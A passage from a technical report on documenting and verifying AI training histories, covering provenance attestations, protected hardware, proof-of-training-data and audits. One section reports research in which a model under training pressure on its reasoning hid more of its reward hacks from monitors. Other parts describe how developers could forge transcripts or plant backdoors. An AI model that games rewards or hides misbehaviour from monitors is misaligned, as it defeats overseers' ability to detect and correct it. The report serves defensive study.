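Level 3 requires a fresh environment for each build and forbids one build from influencing the environment of the next, but a crashed training run has to continue from the state it was in. Tern could treat each restart as a new build with the last checkpoint as a declared input. A run that crashed forty times would then have forty-one records, and a verifier would need all of them because each covers only its own segment. The checkpoint must also contain the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these take up about 560 GB at 32 bits each, four times as much as the 16-bit weights. The files used to restart a run therefore differ from those evaluated later and need their own digests. The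 record must also give the run's position in the dataset, or the resumed run may repeat some examples and miss others.

SLSA's weakest requirement covers the files fetched during a build, which matter most for a model because they include the training data. Even at Level 3, the list of these files only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis. For a compiled program, a library missing from the list is usually a minor flaw, because the source code determines most of what the program does. But a model developer could leave an entire dataset off the list and still meet Level 3, provided that the training code, rather than the user who started the run, specified the download.

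The data may also not exist when the run begins. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts are the training data, so there is no finished dataset to hash at the start. A developer can hash the task list and the grader's code beforehand, then hash the attempts in batches as they come in. Keeping all the attempts is a separate decision, and it costs more because they can take up a lot of storage.

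Re-running a large training job usually gives different weights, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain. Training can still qualify for SLSA Levels 1 to 3, which don't require repeatable builds. But it usually can't use an option that SLSA allows for ordinary software, where a second, independent platform repeats the build, gets the same bytes and issues its own record, so that a verifier need not rely on the original platform alone. Early drafts of SLSA had a fourth level that required repeatable builds, a fixed set of inputs and a complete list of those inputs. The designers may bring back some of these requirements, which much of today's large-scale training would not meet.

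The levels are still useful for the question of who writes the record, which is much the same for a model as for a program. Marlow would do well to have its training platform sign records to the Level 2 standard and to add a complete list of datasets, which SLSA doesn't require.

### Bills of materials, model cards and experiment logs

Companies already keep other documents about their models, such as a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable. People use software bills of materials mainly to look up known vulnerabilities and check licences, which requires detailed information about what is in a product. Build provenance is less detailed because the build platform can attest only to what is observable from outside the build.

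Two formats now have fields for AI. SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, added an AI profile in version 3.0, with entries for a model's type, hyperparameters, training information, data preprocessing, performance metrics, limitations and energy use. A companion profile describes datasets, including how they were collected and their known biases, and SPDX can record which datasets a model was trained and tested on. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, places a structured model card inside the component list. It also has a "pedigree" entry, where Marlow could name Tern's base model as an ancestor. Both formats can include digests and signatures, but neither requires them. A valid file can therefore describe "ranked-answers-v4" in detail without identifying the exact bytes of that model.

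Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short accounts, written for people to read, of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Large developers publish longer versions called system cards, which tend to describe training as broadly as Anthropic does for Opus 4.5. In its card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google likewise describes the data by type and mentions removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality.

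Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record the settings, the error at each step, the code version and often the load on each chip while a run is in progress. Of the records described in this section, these are the ones engineers consult when something has gone wrong. However, anyone with write access can usually edit or delete entries, and engineers have ordinary reasons to do so, such as clearing out failed runs.

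| Record | What it holds | Who signs it | Does it give the model's digest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto training attestation | Inputs, code, settings and run details for one stage | The training platform, or a person with a key | Always |
| SPDX 3.0 AI profile | Components, training information, metrics, limitations, links to datasets | Optionally the producer | Optionally |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | Components, an embedded model card, ancestors | Optionally the producer | Optionally |
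| Model card or system card | Intended use, broad description of data, test results | Normally nobody | Rarely |
| Experiment log | Settings, errors and system data throughout the run | Normally nobody | Sometimes, for files stored in the tracker |

Marlow can keep both a short attestation and a detailed experiment log by including the digest of the exported log in the attestation, as the `logSha256` field does above. SLSA has an optional field for the same purpose. Once the platform has signed that digest, nobody can change the exported log undetected, and an investigator who needs the detail two years later can confirm that the log is the original. Marlow still has to keep the log, because it can't be recovered from the digest.

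### When training scores the written reasoning

Whether the scoring process in a training run could see the model's written reasoning, and so reward or penalise it, looks too minor to record until someone needs to know. Developers read that reasoning partly to catch reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The plan for such a shortcut often appears in the written reasoning.

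Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than longer training, caused the drop in mentions.

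Anyone monitoring the first run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter. A more careful reader who spotted every hack the model mentioned would still have missed 112 out of 1,000 at the start and 364 at the end. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so these numbers don't apply to Gemini 4 Argon. But they show how much the meaning of a clean-looking transcript depends on the training behind it. A later reader can't learn about that training from the transcript and needs a record of the run.

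Developers have also accidentally scored the reasoning of released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had graded chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several of its Instant models and two mini models, despite a policy against doing so. OpenAI had published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, before it disclosed the error. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that could see the reasoning in the transcripts they read. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had made this kind of mistake at least once before its accident with Claude Mythos Preview.

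It is unclear how much harm these accidents did. OpenAI's analyses showed no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It also expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually do damage. The effect may depend on what the grader scores. A grader that marks down any talk of shortcuts would teach a model to stop mentioning them, whereas one that merely has access to the reasoning might reward or punish many different features of it. If so, a yes-or-no entry for "reasoning was graded" would not be enough, and the record should also include what the grader was scoring and in how many training episodes.

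OpenAI found its error by building an automated system to scan old training runs. This was possible only because it still had usable records of those runs. A record of the company's policy or of the intended settings would not have revealed the error. The most useful evidence is a sample of the exact text that reached the grader, stored with digests of the grader's instructions and the reward code.

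Tan and colleagues' list would cover the reward code under code lineage, but someone given a digest of faulty code would have to obtain the code and read it to find the fault. A separate field for what the grader received would be easier to check. Marlow's second run had no live grader, but the people who ranked the answers may have seen the reasoning that preceded each answer. If they marked down answers whose reasoning looked bad, the training could have taught the model to hide such reasoning. Marlow should therefore record which text the rankers saw.

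### Records that the law requires

The main legal duties in Europe come from Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. Besides the public summary of training data, it requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and of its evaluation results. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and give a smaller set of information to companies that build on the model. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

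The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the model's architecture and size, the main stages of training, the sources and selection of data, and the computing power and energy used. A company that signs this chapter commits to updating the form when the model changes, keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, and protecting the information from unintended alteration. Developers of the most capable models must also report on their evaluations and safety measures. The Act presumes that these models pose systemic risk once their training exceeds $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

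The form's entry on model authenticity suggests a secure hash as evidence if the provider distributes the files. If the model is available only as a service, the entry suggests the service's web address, which does not identify a particular set of weights. The entry for parent models takes names and versions. The form also requires a general description of the training process, including what the developer designed the model to optimise for. A developer that had penalised written reasoning by accident, without knowing it, could fill in that entry honestly and still omit the penalty.

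Both companies in the Marlow example may be exempt from this paperwork. The Act exempts providers from keeping technical documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public, unless the model poses systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If Tern trained its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, it used about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. With a suitable licence, Tern would still have to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, but it would not need a detailed training record.

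Marlow probably falls outside the duties as well. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original compute, the lowest threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. Marlow would need to fine-tune on about 80 billion tokens to reach that threshold, but its 48,000 pairs of answers come to fewer than 100 million, even at a generous 2,000 tokens per pair. The Act also has stricter record-keeping rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but a customer service assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

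California's training-data law, AB 2013, applies to developers further down the supply chain. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law also applies to companies that substantially change a system by fine-tuning it, so Marlow would have to describe its own two datasets if it sold the assistant in California. It would not have to publish the datasets' digests, the order of the training runs or the code.

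## Linking the stages and protecting the records from tampering

Each of Marlow's records covers a single stage, so the approver has to connect several of them to trace the history of the 8-bit file. The approver also has to know that nobody has since replaced one with a more favorable version. Marlow can solve most of this problem by including the digests of earlier records in later ones.

### From the 8-bit file back to the base model

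The record of Marlow's second fine-tuning run already contains the digest of the model that the run started from. To turn its records into a chain, Marlow adds the digest of the signed record that came with that model. If $x_i$ is the model after stage $i$, the record $R_i$ contains at least

$$R_i = \mathrm{Signed}\big(H(x_i),\ H(x_{i-1}),\ H(R_{i-1})\big)$$

The last term matters if someone at Marlow later rewrites the record of the first run to leave out a dataset. The model hasn't changed, so its digest still matches. But the rewritten record's digest no longer matches the one stored in the second run's record.

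With shortened digests, the chain looks like this:

| Record | Model produced | Model it started from | Digest of that model's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit conversion | `2e88...f6c3` | Candidate 3, `9f2c...41ab` | `b7d0...1e94` |
| Second fine-tuning run | `9f2c...41ab` | `run-1-final`, `51d0...c7e2` | `640a...d3f8` |
| First fine-tuning run | `51d0...c7e2` | Tern's base model, `a47d...9b10` | None |

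The approver hashes the 8-bit file and uses the digest to find the conversion record, which gives the digest of candidate 3 as its input. The conversion record also contains the digest of the second run's record, so the approver fetches that record, hashes it and gets the expected `b7d0...1e94`. The same two comparisons lead to the first run and then to Tern's base model, whose digest matches the manifest that Tern signed. The chain stops there because Tern has published no record of its own training. The approver checks the signature on each record but doesn't need the 140 GB files from the intermediate stages.

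A full chain has branches, because each run also takes in datasets, which can have their own records. Sharif proposes a format for dataset records in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit for discussion as a possible internet standard. A developer would hash every document in the training corpus, combine the digests in a Merkle tree and sign the root. Tern could publish the root without publishing the corpus, and later prove to an auditor that a particular document was in the corpus. The signature would not prove that Tern trained on that corpus, or that it used nothing else. The draft also proposes a signed record for quantisation. It is not a standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

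### What happens when a record is missing

Suppose the record of the first fine-tuning run disappears. The remaining signatures are still valid, and the approver can still trace the 8-bit file to candidate 3 and its record. The next step fails because it requires the document with the digest `640a...d3f8`, which nobody can produce. The approver knows the digest of `run-1-final` but not where that model came from, so they can't trace the product back to Tern's base model or to the data from the first run.

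Marlow can't fill the gap with a new record written from memory, since the new record's digest would be different. But it could rewrite and re-sign all three records, and the new chain would pass every check. Only someone who had kept the old chain could expose the change. Marlow should therefore send each record to a transparency log, or at least to another company, as soon as the record exists.

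Digests also don't reveal a skipped stage. If the deployment team had converted `run-1-final` by mistake, the model would have missed its training to refuse harmful requests, and the chain would be shorter but unbroken. To catch this, the approver needs a written policy that lists the expected stages, their order and who may sign for each. The in-toto framework supports such policies. Sun and Evans (2026), who work on security at Dell, built a chain from existing tools for lineage, attestation and signing. They reported in a conference talk that it detected unverified and out-of-order stages.

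Undeclared inputs are harder to catch. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that even ordinary software builds often list their dependencies incorrectly, and that one testing method found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. A chain only links records, so it will omit any dataset that Marlow's records leave out. A program that monitors which files the run loads would help, but Marlow's administrators could alter it.

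### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Recent versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can use them without rewriting their training software. The processor can also sign a report of what it is running. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere obtains and checks that report.

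Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a version for language models that uses Intel TDX. For Marlow's second fine-tuning run, it would work as follows:

1. As the virtual machine is starting, the processor's TDX module hashes the image that contains the training program. The result is called the measurement.
2. Whoever requests the evidence supplies a fresh random number.
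3. The training program does its work, hashes its inputs and outputs, and passes these digests and the random number to the TDX module.
4. The processor combines them with the measurement in a report, and authenticates the report with a secret key. A separate protected program checks the report and converts it into a signed statement called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the quote.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the checks in the last step. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the measurement must match a value the verifier already trusts, and the random number must be fresh so that nobody can reuse an old quote.

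To get the trusted value, someone must read the training program, build the image from it and compute the measurement in advance. If a Marlow engineer then edits the program to leave a dataset off the record, the measurement changes and the verifier sees that it doesn't match the trusted value.

Marlow can also keep the key that signs its records in a separate service, which releases the key only to a virtual machine with the expected measurement. The edited program would still run, but it couldn't sign anything. This would help Marlow with the requirement it found hardest in SLSA's Level 3, because the engineers who administer the machines could no longer reach the key.

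The measurement covers only the virtual machine's initial state. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, warn that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch can replace the weights in memory after the program has hashed them. The quote would be unchanged. Their prototype, EVOLVE, passes nearly every write to memory through a monitor, which marks the result as invalid if any code outside the requested operation tries to change it. In their tests, the average request took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. Those models are tiny compared with Marlow's, so the slowdown for a language model is unknown.

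### How Atlas combines the chain with protected hardware

Atlas, the Intel Labs design by Spoczynski and colleagues, applies both methods to a model's whole life cycle. It assumes that several companies take part and some may be dishonest. It covers skipped training steps, concealed datasets, a cloud company that poisons the data, and a download site that attaches a signature to the wrong model. These parties may also work together. The attacker succeeds if a trusted service issues a legitimate signature for a tampered artefact.

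The design has seven requirements:

| Requirement | How Atlas tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| Verifiers can detect changes to an artefact | Digests of every input and output |
| Every change to a model leaves an authenticated record | A signed attestation at the end of each operation |
| Verifiers can check lineage and notice omitted or mis-ordered stages | The digest of each input's attestation inside the output's attestation |
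| Unauthorised people can't interfere with a running job | Trusted execution environments |
| Owners control who sees their data and models | The same isolation, with optional encryption of the outputs |
| Atlas works with any training or evaluation software | A client that runs beside the existing software |
| The extra computing and storage costs are small | Caching, parallel checks and linked logs |

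The attestation client runs on the cloud company's system next to the training job, hashes the job's inputs and outputs, and tracks changes to the weights, settings and configuration. When the operation ends, the client signs the record with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment. In the prototype, the client connects to Kubeflow, a common tool for managing machine-learning jobs, and writes its records in C2PA, a format that camera makers and news organisations originally adopted to show where a photograph came from.

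A transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor stores the records, along with the expected digests of artefacts and system components, which the paper calls golden values. Atlas can keep a separate Merkle tree for each job and include each tree's root in the root of the next. If each of Marlow's fine-tuning runs had its own tree, changing any entry from the first run would also change the second run's root. A verifier can therefore check that the earlier history is unchanged without rechecking all of it.

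Verification takes place whenever a job takes in an artefact, so a problem can stop the work early. Before Marlow's second run loaded `run-1-final`, Atlas would check three things in order:

1. The expected parties signed the records, and the model's digest matches its golden value.
2. The first run used the expected software and operations, according to evidence from the protected hardware.
3. The chain of earlier records holds, as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

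### What the Atlas tests measured

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a small language model of a type that dates from 2018. The other used BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The versions they used were built on base models of about 2 billion parameters, while Marlow's model is 35 times that size.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mostly from writing records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50% compared with an unoptimised version of Atlas. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and leave fuller benchmarks to later work. The results suggest that the overhead is acceptable for small models, but they are weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 32 GPUs. The two jobs tested overhead and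 compatibility, and no attacker tried to defeat the system.

Atlas also assumes that the log's operator, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy, which might not be true in a real deployment. The Merkle trees protect old entries, but the operator also maintains the golden values and could list a tampered training program as the approved one. The prototype adds another weakness by running the verification software inside the client, on the same system it is supposed to check. Spoczynski and colleagues did this for convenience, and a production version would need to run the software elsewhere.

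The design also assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws and that everyone manages their keys well. It does not cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

Spoczynski and colleagues say that Atlas's records can be used to detect dependencies that a producer failed to declare. This should work for a file that the training job loads while the client is monitoring it. It won't work if the producer mixes the undeclared material into a dataset before the first recorded stage, because Atlas will then record one file with a valid digest.

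### GPUs and training on many machines in 2026

The prototype's largest technical gap was the GPU, which does nearly all the arithmetic in training. Atlas protected data moving between the CPU and the GPU, but support for attesting the GPU was still poor when Intel published the design in 2025. An accurate report from the CPU could therefore accompany a result that someone had altered on the GPU.

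PAL\*M closes this gap for a single GPU by using NVIDIA's H100, which has a confidential mode and can sign a report of its own firmware and configuration. The protected virtual machine exchanges keys with the GPU before any work begins, and the final evidence includes the GPU's report.

PAL\*M also fixes a problem with large datasets. Atlas hashes a dataset as a whole file, but training software usually leaves the file on disk and reads records from it in random order. Someone who controls the disk could change a record after Atlas has hashed the file and before the training program reads it. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record $d_i$ as the program reads it, together with its position $i$, and multiply the results:

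$$D = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

Here $h$ converts a record to a large number, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so one pass through the dataset gives the same $D$ however the program shuffles it. Including the position reveals an attacker who supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, or roughly two minutes for Marlow's 48,000 pairs. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning took 262 minutes with PAL\*M and 258 without it. Quantising the same model took 813 seconds with PAL\*M and 774 without it. These comparisons leave out any time added by the protected hardware, because the runs without PAL\*M also used it.

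Several GPUs in one machine can now work in confidential mode too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s, which are a generation newer than the H100. Confidential mode made each training step 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit arithmetic, and 24% longer in a test that used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent each other. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

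*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines what a customer can verify on a machine with eight of the related B300 GPUs. The customer can check the evidence for the virtual machine, each GPU's report and confidential mode, and whether the connections between the GPUs appear healthy. The cloud company controls the program that sets up the switches between the GPUs and the routing tables that direct their traffic, and the customer can't check either. Encryption limits what a dishonest cloud company could do with the traffic, but the customer still has to trust the company to have configured the switches properly.

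Training across several machines is further behind. Large clusters usually rely on network cards that read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this on the hardware Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data has to travel through the CPU at each end, over a much slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on training. A new hardware standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards share the same protection, but their system still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support in June 2026.

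The evidence would also have to cover every machine and the messages between them. PAL\*M's method helps because each machine could compute $D$ for its own share of the data and a verifier could multiply the results. Nobody has yet shown what to do when one machine among hundreds is compromised, and both PAL\*M and Atlas leave multi-machine training to future work.

Marlow could avoid the problem by using one newer machine. Its second run used 32 H100s, probably in four machines of eight. The weights, gradients and optimiser state need about 840 GB, which is too much for eight H100s with 80 GB each. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, so the run should fit, although it would probably take longer.

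Tern doesn't have this option. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode, eight B200s would take about 45 years to complete a pretraining run of $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. For now, hardware evidence is realistic for Marlow's part of the history but not for the much larger part it inherited.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Protected hardware can also control who can open a model file. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in such hardware, released a preview of an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the standard as meant for developers whose customers want to run a confidential model on their own infrastructure. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's system proves that it meets the developer's conditions.

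In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a procedure for releasing a model's decryption key to a customer's machine. A manifest identifies the weights and lists the accepted measurements of the software that may run them. It is signed by the model's builder and by the custodian, who operates the service that holds the key. When the customer's software asks for the key, the service sends a single-use challenge. The software returns hardware evidence tied to that challenge and to a temporary public key. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so only the machine that supplied the evidence can read it. The software must then renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving the model and erase the key.

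The manifest can also link to an OpenSSF signature, which would connect this control to the chain of records. Marlow could use it to make sure the cloud company opened the 8-bit file only with approved software.

So far, the public tests cover only the logic. In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The hardware evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder and no model was involved. The public suite of 91 tests also uses invented root certificates and skips the cryptographic checks for GPUs. OPAQUE told Pogorelec's publication that it had separately run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Users can't confirm this from the demonstration and would have to repeat the test on the machines they plan to use.

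Siddique acknowledges that an approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, that function will still work. Pogorelec adds that a hardware signature can be valid even if an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the chip, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on these processors.

How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. Marlow rents its hardware, so its engineers would have to get into the cloud company's building to attack a chip. If Tern attested its own pretraining in its own data centre, it would have unlimited access to the processors and a possible motive to misreport what they did. A verifier should therefore give Tern's hardware evidence less weight unless another party controlled the building or inspected the machines.

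## Checking a training history by re-running or proving it

Attestations and protected hardware give Marlow's approver a record of a training run made by a trusted program. A verifier who doesn't trust that program, or who suspects the developer of tampering with the chips, can check the computation directly. The most direct way is to train the model again and compare the weights, but that takes as much compute as the original run.

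*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a version of this task called proof-of-training-data. A prover, normally the developer, gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier must check whether training on that data produces the final weights, using a small fraction of the computing power the original training took. A government that retrained every model instead would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

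The transcript has to meet two conditions. Each checkpoint must follow from the previous one by training on the declared data, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness. The prover must also be unable to find a second, more innocuous dataset that would produce the same weights if the model were actually trained on it, which they call uniqueness. Without the second condition, a developer could easily forge a transcript, for example by presenting the finished model as the "random" starting point and claiming to have done almost no training.

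### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The idea of checking a transcript comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The model's trainer can produce intermediate checkpoints that a thief who copied only the finished weights would lack. The verifier picks a few pairs of consecutive checkpoints, favouring those with the largest change in weights, then reruns the training between them and checks whether the results are close to the reported ones. The method is designed to stop only forgers who use less computing power than the original training took.

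Other researchers soon found ways to forge transcripts. Choi and colleagues describe four:

- The forger picks starting weights close to the final ones that still pass statistical tests for randomness.
- The forger adds carefully chosen noise to the training examples, or reorders genuine examples, so that each step moves the weights towards the target.
- The forger glues the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides the data that the second run used earlier on.
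- The forger disguises the jump between two glued runs by inserting invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the two ends.

A dishonest developer is harder to guard against than a thief, because the developer has plenty of computing power and a genuine transcript to edit. Choi and colleagues therefore aim to stop any forger with feasible resources. They don't prove that their checks achieve this, and they describe the checks as an opening proposal.

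### Committing to the data order

The first two attacks work only if the forger can choose the starting weights or the data to suit the target. Choi and colleagues take away that choice by deriving both the starting weights and the data order from the dataset itself. The developer hashes every training example $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the digests together with a short number $s_{\text{rand}}$, and hashes the result to get a seed:

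$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

A public random-number generator turns $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one document changes both completely. A forger can't design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because editing the example also changes the weights the model will have when it trains on that example. An honest developer can change $s_{\text{rand}}$ to repeat an experiment with the examples in a different order.

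Marlow's fine-tuning runs start from existing weights, so only the data order would come from the seed. The signed digest of the parent model fixes the starting point. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which has no finished dataset to hash beforehand.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The verifier still has to confirm that the developer followed the declared order. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$ as

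$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$ and then slowly fades. The verifier tests 1% of the examples from each segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints) and looks for the jump where the transcript says it should be. This doesn't require any training, so it adds only about 1.3% to the cost of the original run.

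Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The average memory peaked at the matching checkpoint. This effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

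They then forged parts of their own GPT-2 transcripts:

| Forgery | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints don't remember the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The loss curve can look normal, but the invented checkpoints don't remember their data |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The memory test distinguishes all three from honest training |
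| Adding undeclared data to a segment (50% more of the same kind, or 5% of computer code) | The memory test finds nothing, but the weights move unusually far and retraining gives a different result |

The last forgery is the most worrying for someone judging a model's safety, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized a text they don't know about. Catching it depends on retraining the right segment. If the developer adds data to most segments, a few random checks will probably find some of it. If the developer adds a lot to one segment, the verifier can detect it from the unusual change in the weights. But both checks can miss a modest addition to a few segments.

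Other forgeries may also be possible. A developer could insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) with very little data or a tiny direct edit to the weights. They could also secretly lower the learning rate to shrink a suspicious jump. Choi and colleagues did not test whether these forgeries would work without making the model worse, or what happens when a developer combines several.

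### How many segments to replay

To replay a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of that segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The starting checkpoint must hold the full training state, including that of the random-number generator, just as it must for restarting a crashed run.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training runs behind scientific results, the developer hashes the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The choice then depends on a number that doesn't exist until after the root is published, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. Once the choice is known, the developer can delete the other checkpoints from that epoch.

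If $k$ of $N$ segments are false and the verifier replays $s$ at random, the chance of missing every false one is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{s}{N}\right)^k$$

If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, a verifier who replays 100 at random will miss all 10 about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If only one segment is false, the verifier will miss it 90% of the time. To reduce the risk to 5%, the verifier would have to replay about 260 segments in the first case and 950 in the second.

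Random replay is therefore good at catching a contractor who skips some of the training to save money. Skipping a tenth of it means falsifying about 100 segments, and 100 random replays would miss all of them less than once in 30,000 audits. Random replay is much worse at catching sabotage. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and these would fit in a single segment.

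Marlow's second fine-tuning run took only about 120 GPU-hours, so a colleague outside the training team could repeat the whole run rather than a sample of it. Tern's pretraining run is far larger. If it took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, replaying 1% of it would take about 43,000 hours on one H100, or nearly two days on 1,000 of them.

### Choosing segments by their warning signs

A verifier can improve its odds of detecting a false history by retraining segments that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues retrain every segment that fails one of the checks that need less compute, plus a few chosen at random. The random ones are necessary because if a developer adds data to every segment, all of them are abnormal and none stands out.

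Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested how much it helps to target checks at unusual training steps when a client audits an outsourced fine-tuning run. Their system ranks steps by how sharply the loss changed and how far the weights moved. It makes about 80% of its checks on the 15% of steps with the most unusual values and spreads the rest over the whole run.

They falsified five steps in each of several 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the false steps used four times the agreed learning rate, three of the five landed in the top 15% in every run. The verifier then needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, compared with 74 under random choice. When the false steps skipped the weight update instead, only one of the 15 false steps in three runs landed in the top group, and targeting did worse than random choice in two of those runs.

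Targeting had a similar effect on audit time. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it cut the time by 49% and 67% for altered learning rates but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real verifier wouldn't have. The developer also supplies the values used for the ranking, so it could make false steps look ordinary.

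Checking even a few steps can take a long time, because the verifier has to re-run the training from the last checkpoint saved before each chosen step. In a 100-step test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a random audit caught a step whose reported weight change was zero when the real one was about 0.085. The audit stopped there, but it had already taken 145 seconds, or 40% as long as the training.

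### Why honest reruns disagree

Honest reruns round numbers differently because a GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPU models add the parts in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. The same seed produces different random numbers on different kinds of chip. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. Data-loading software may also change the order of the examples when the number of GPUs changes. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such tiny ways can produce meaningfully different models.

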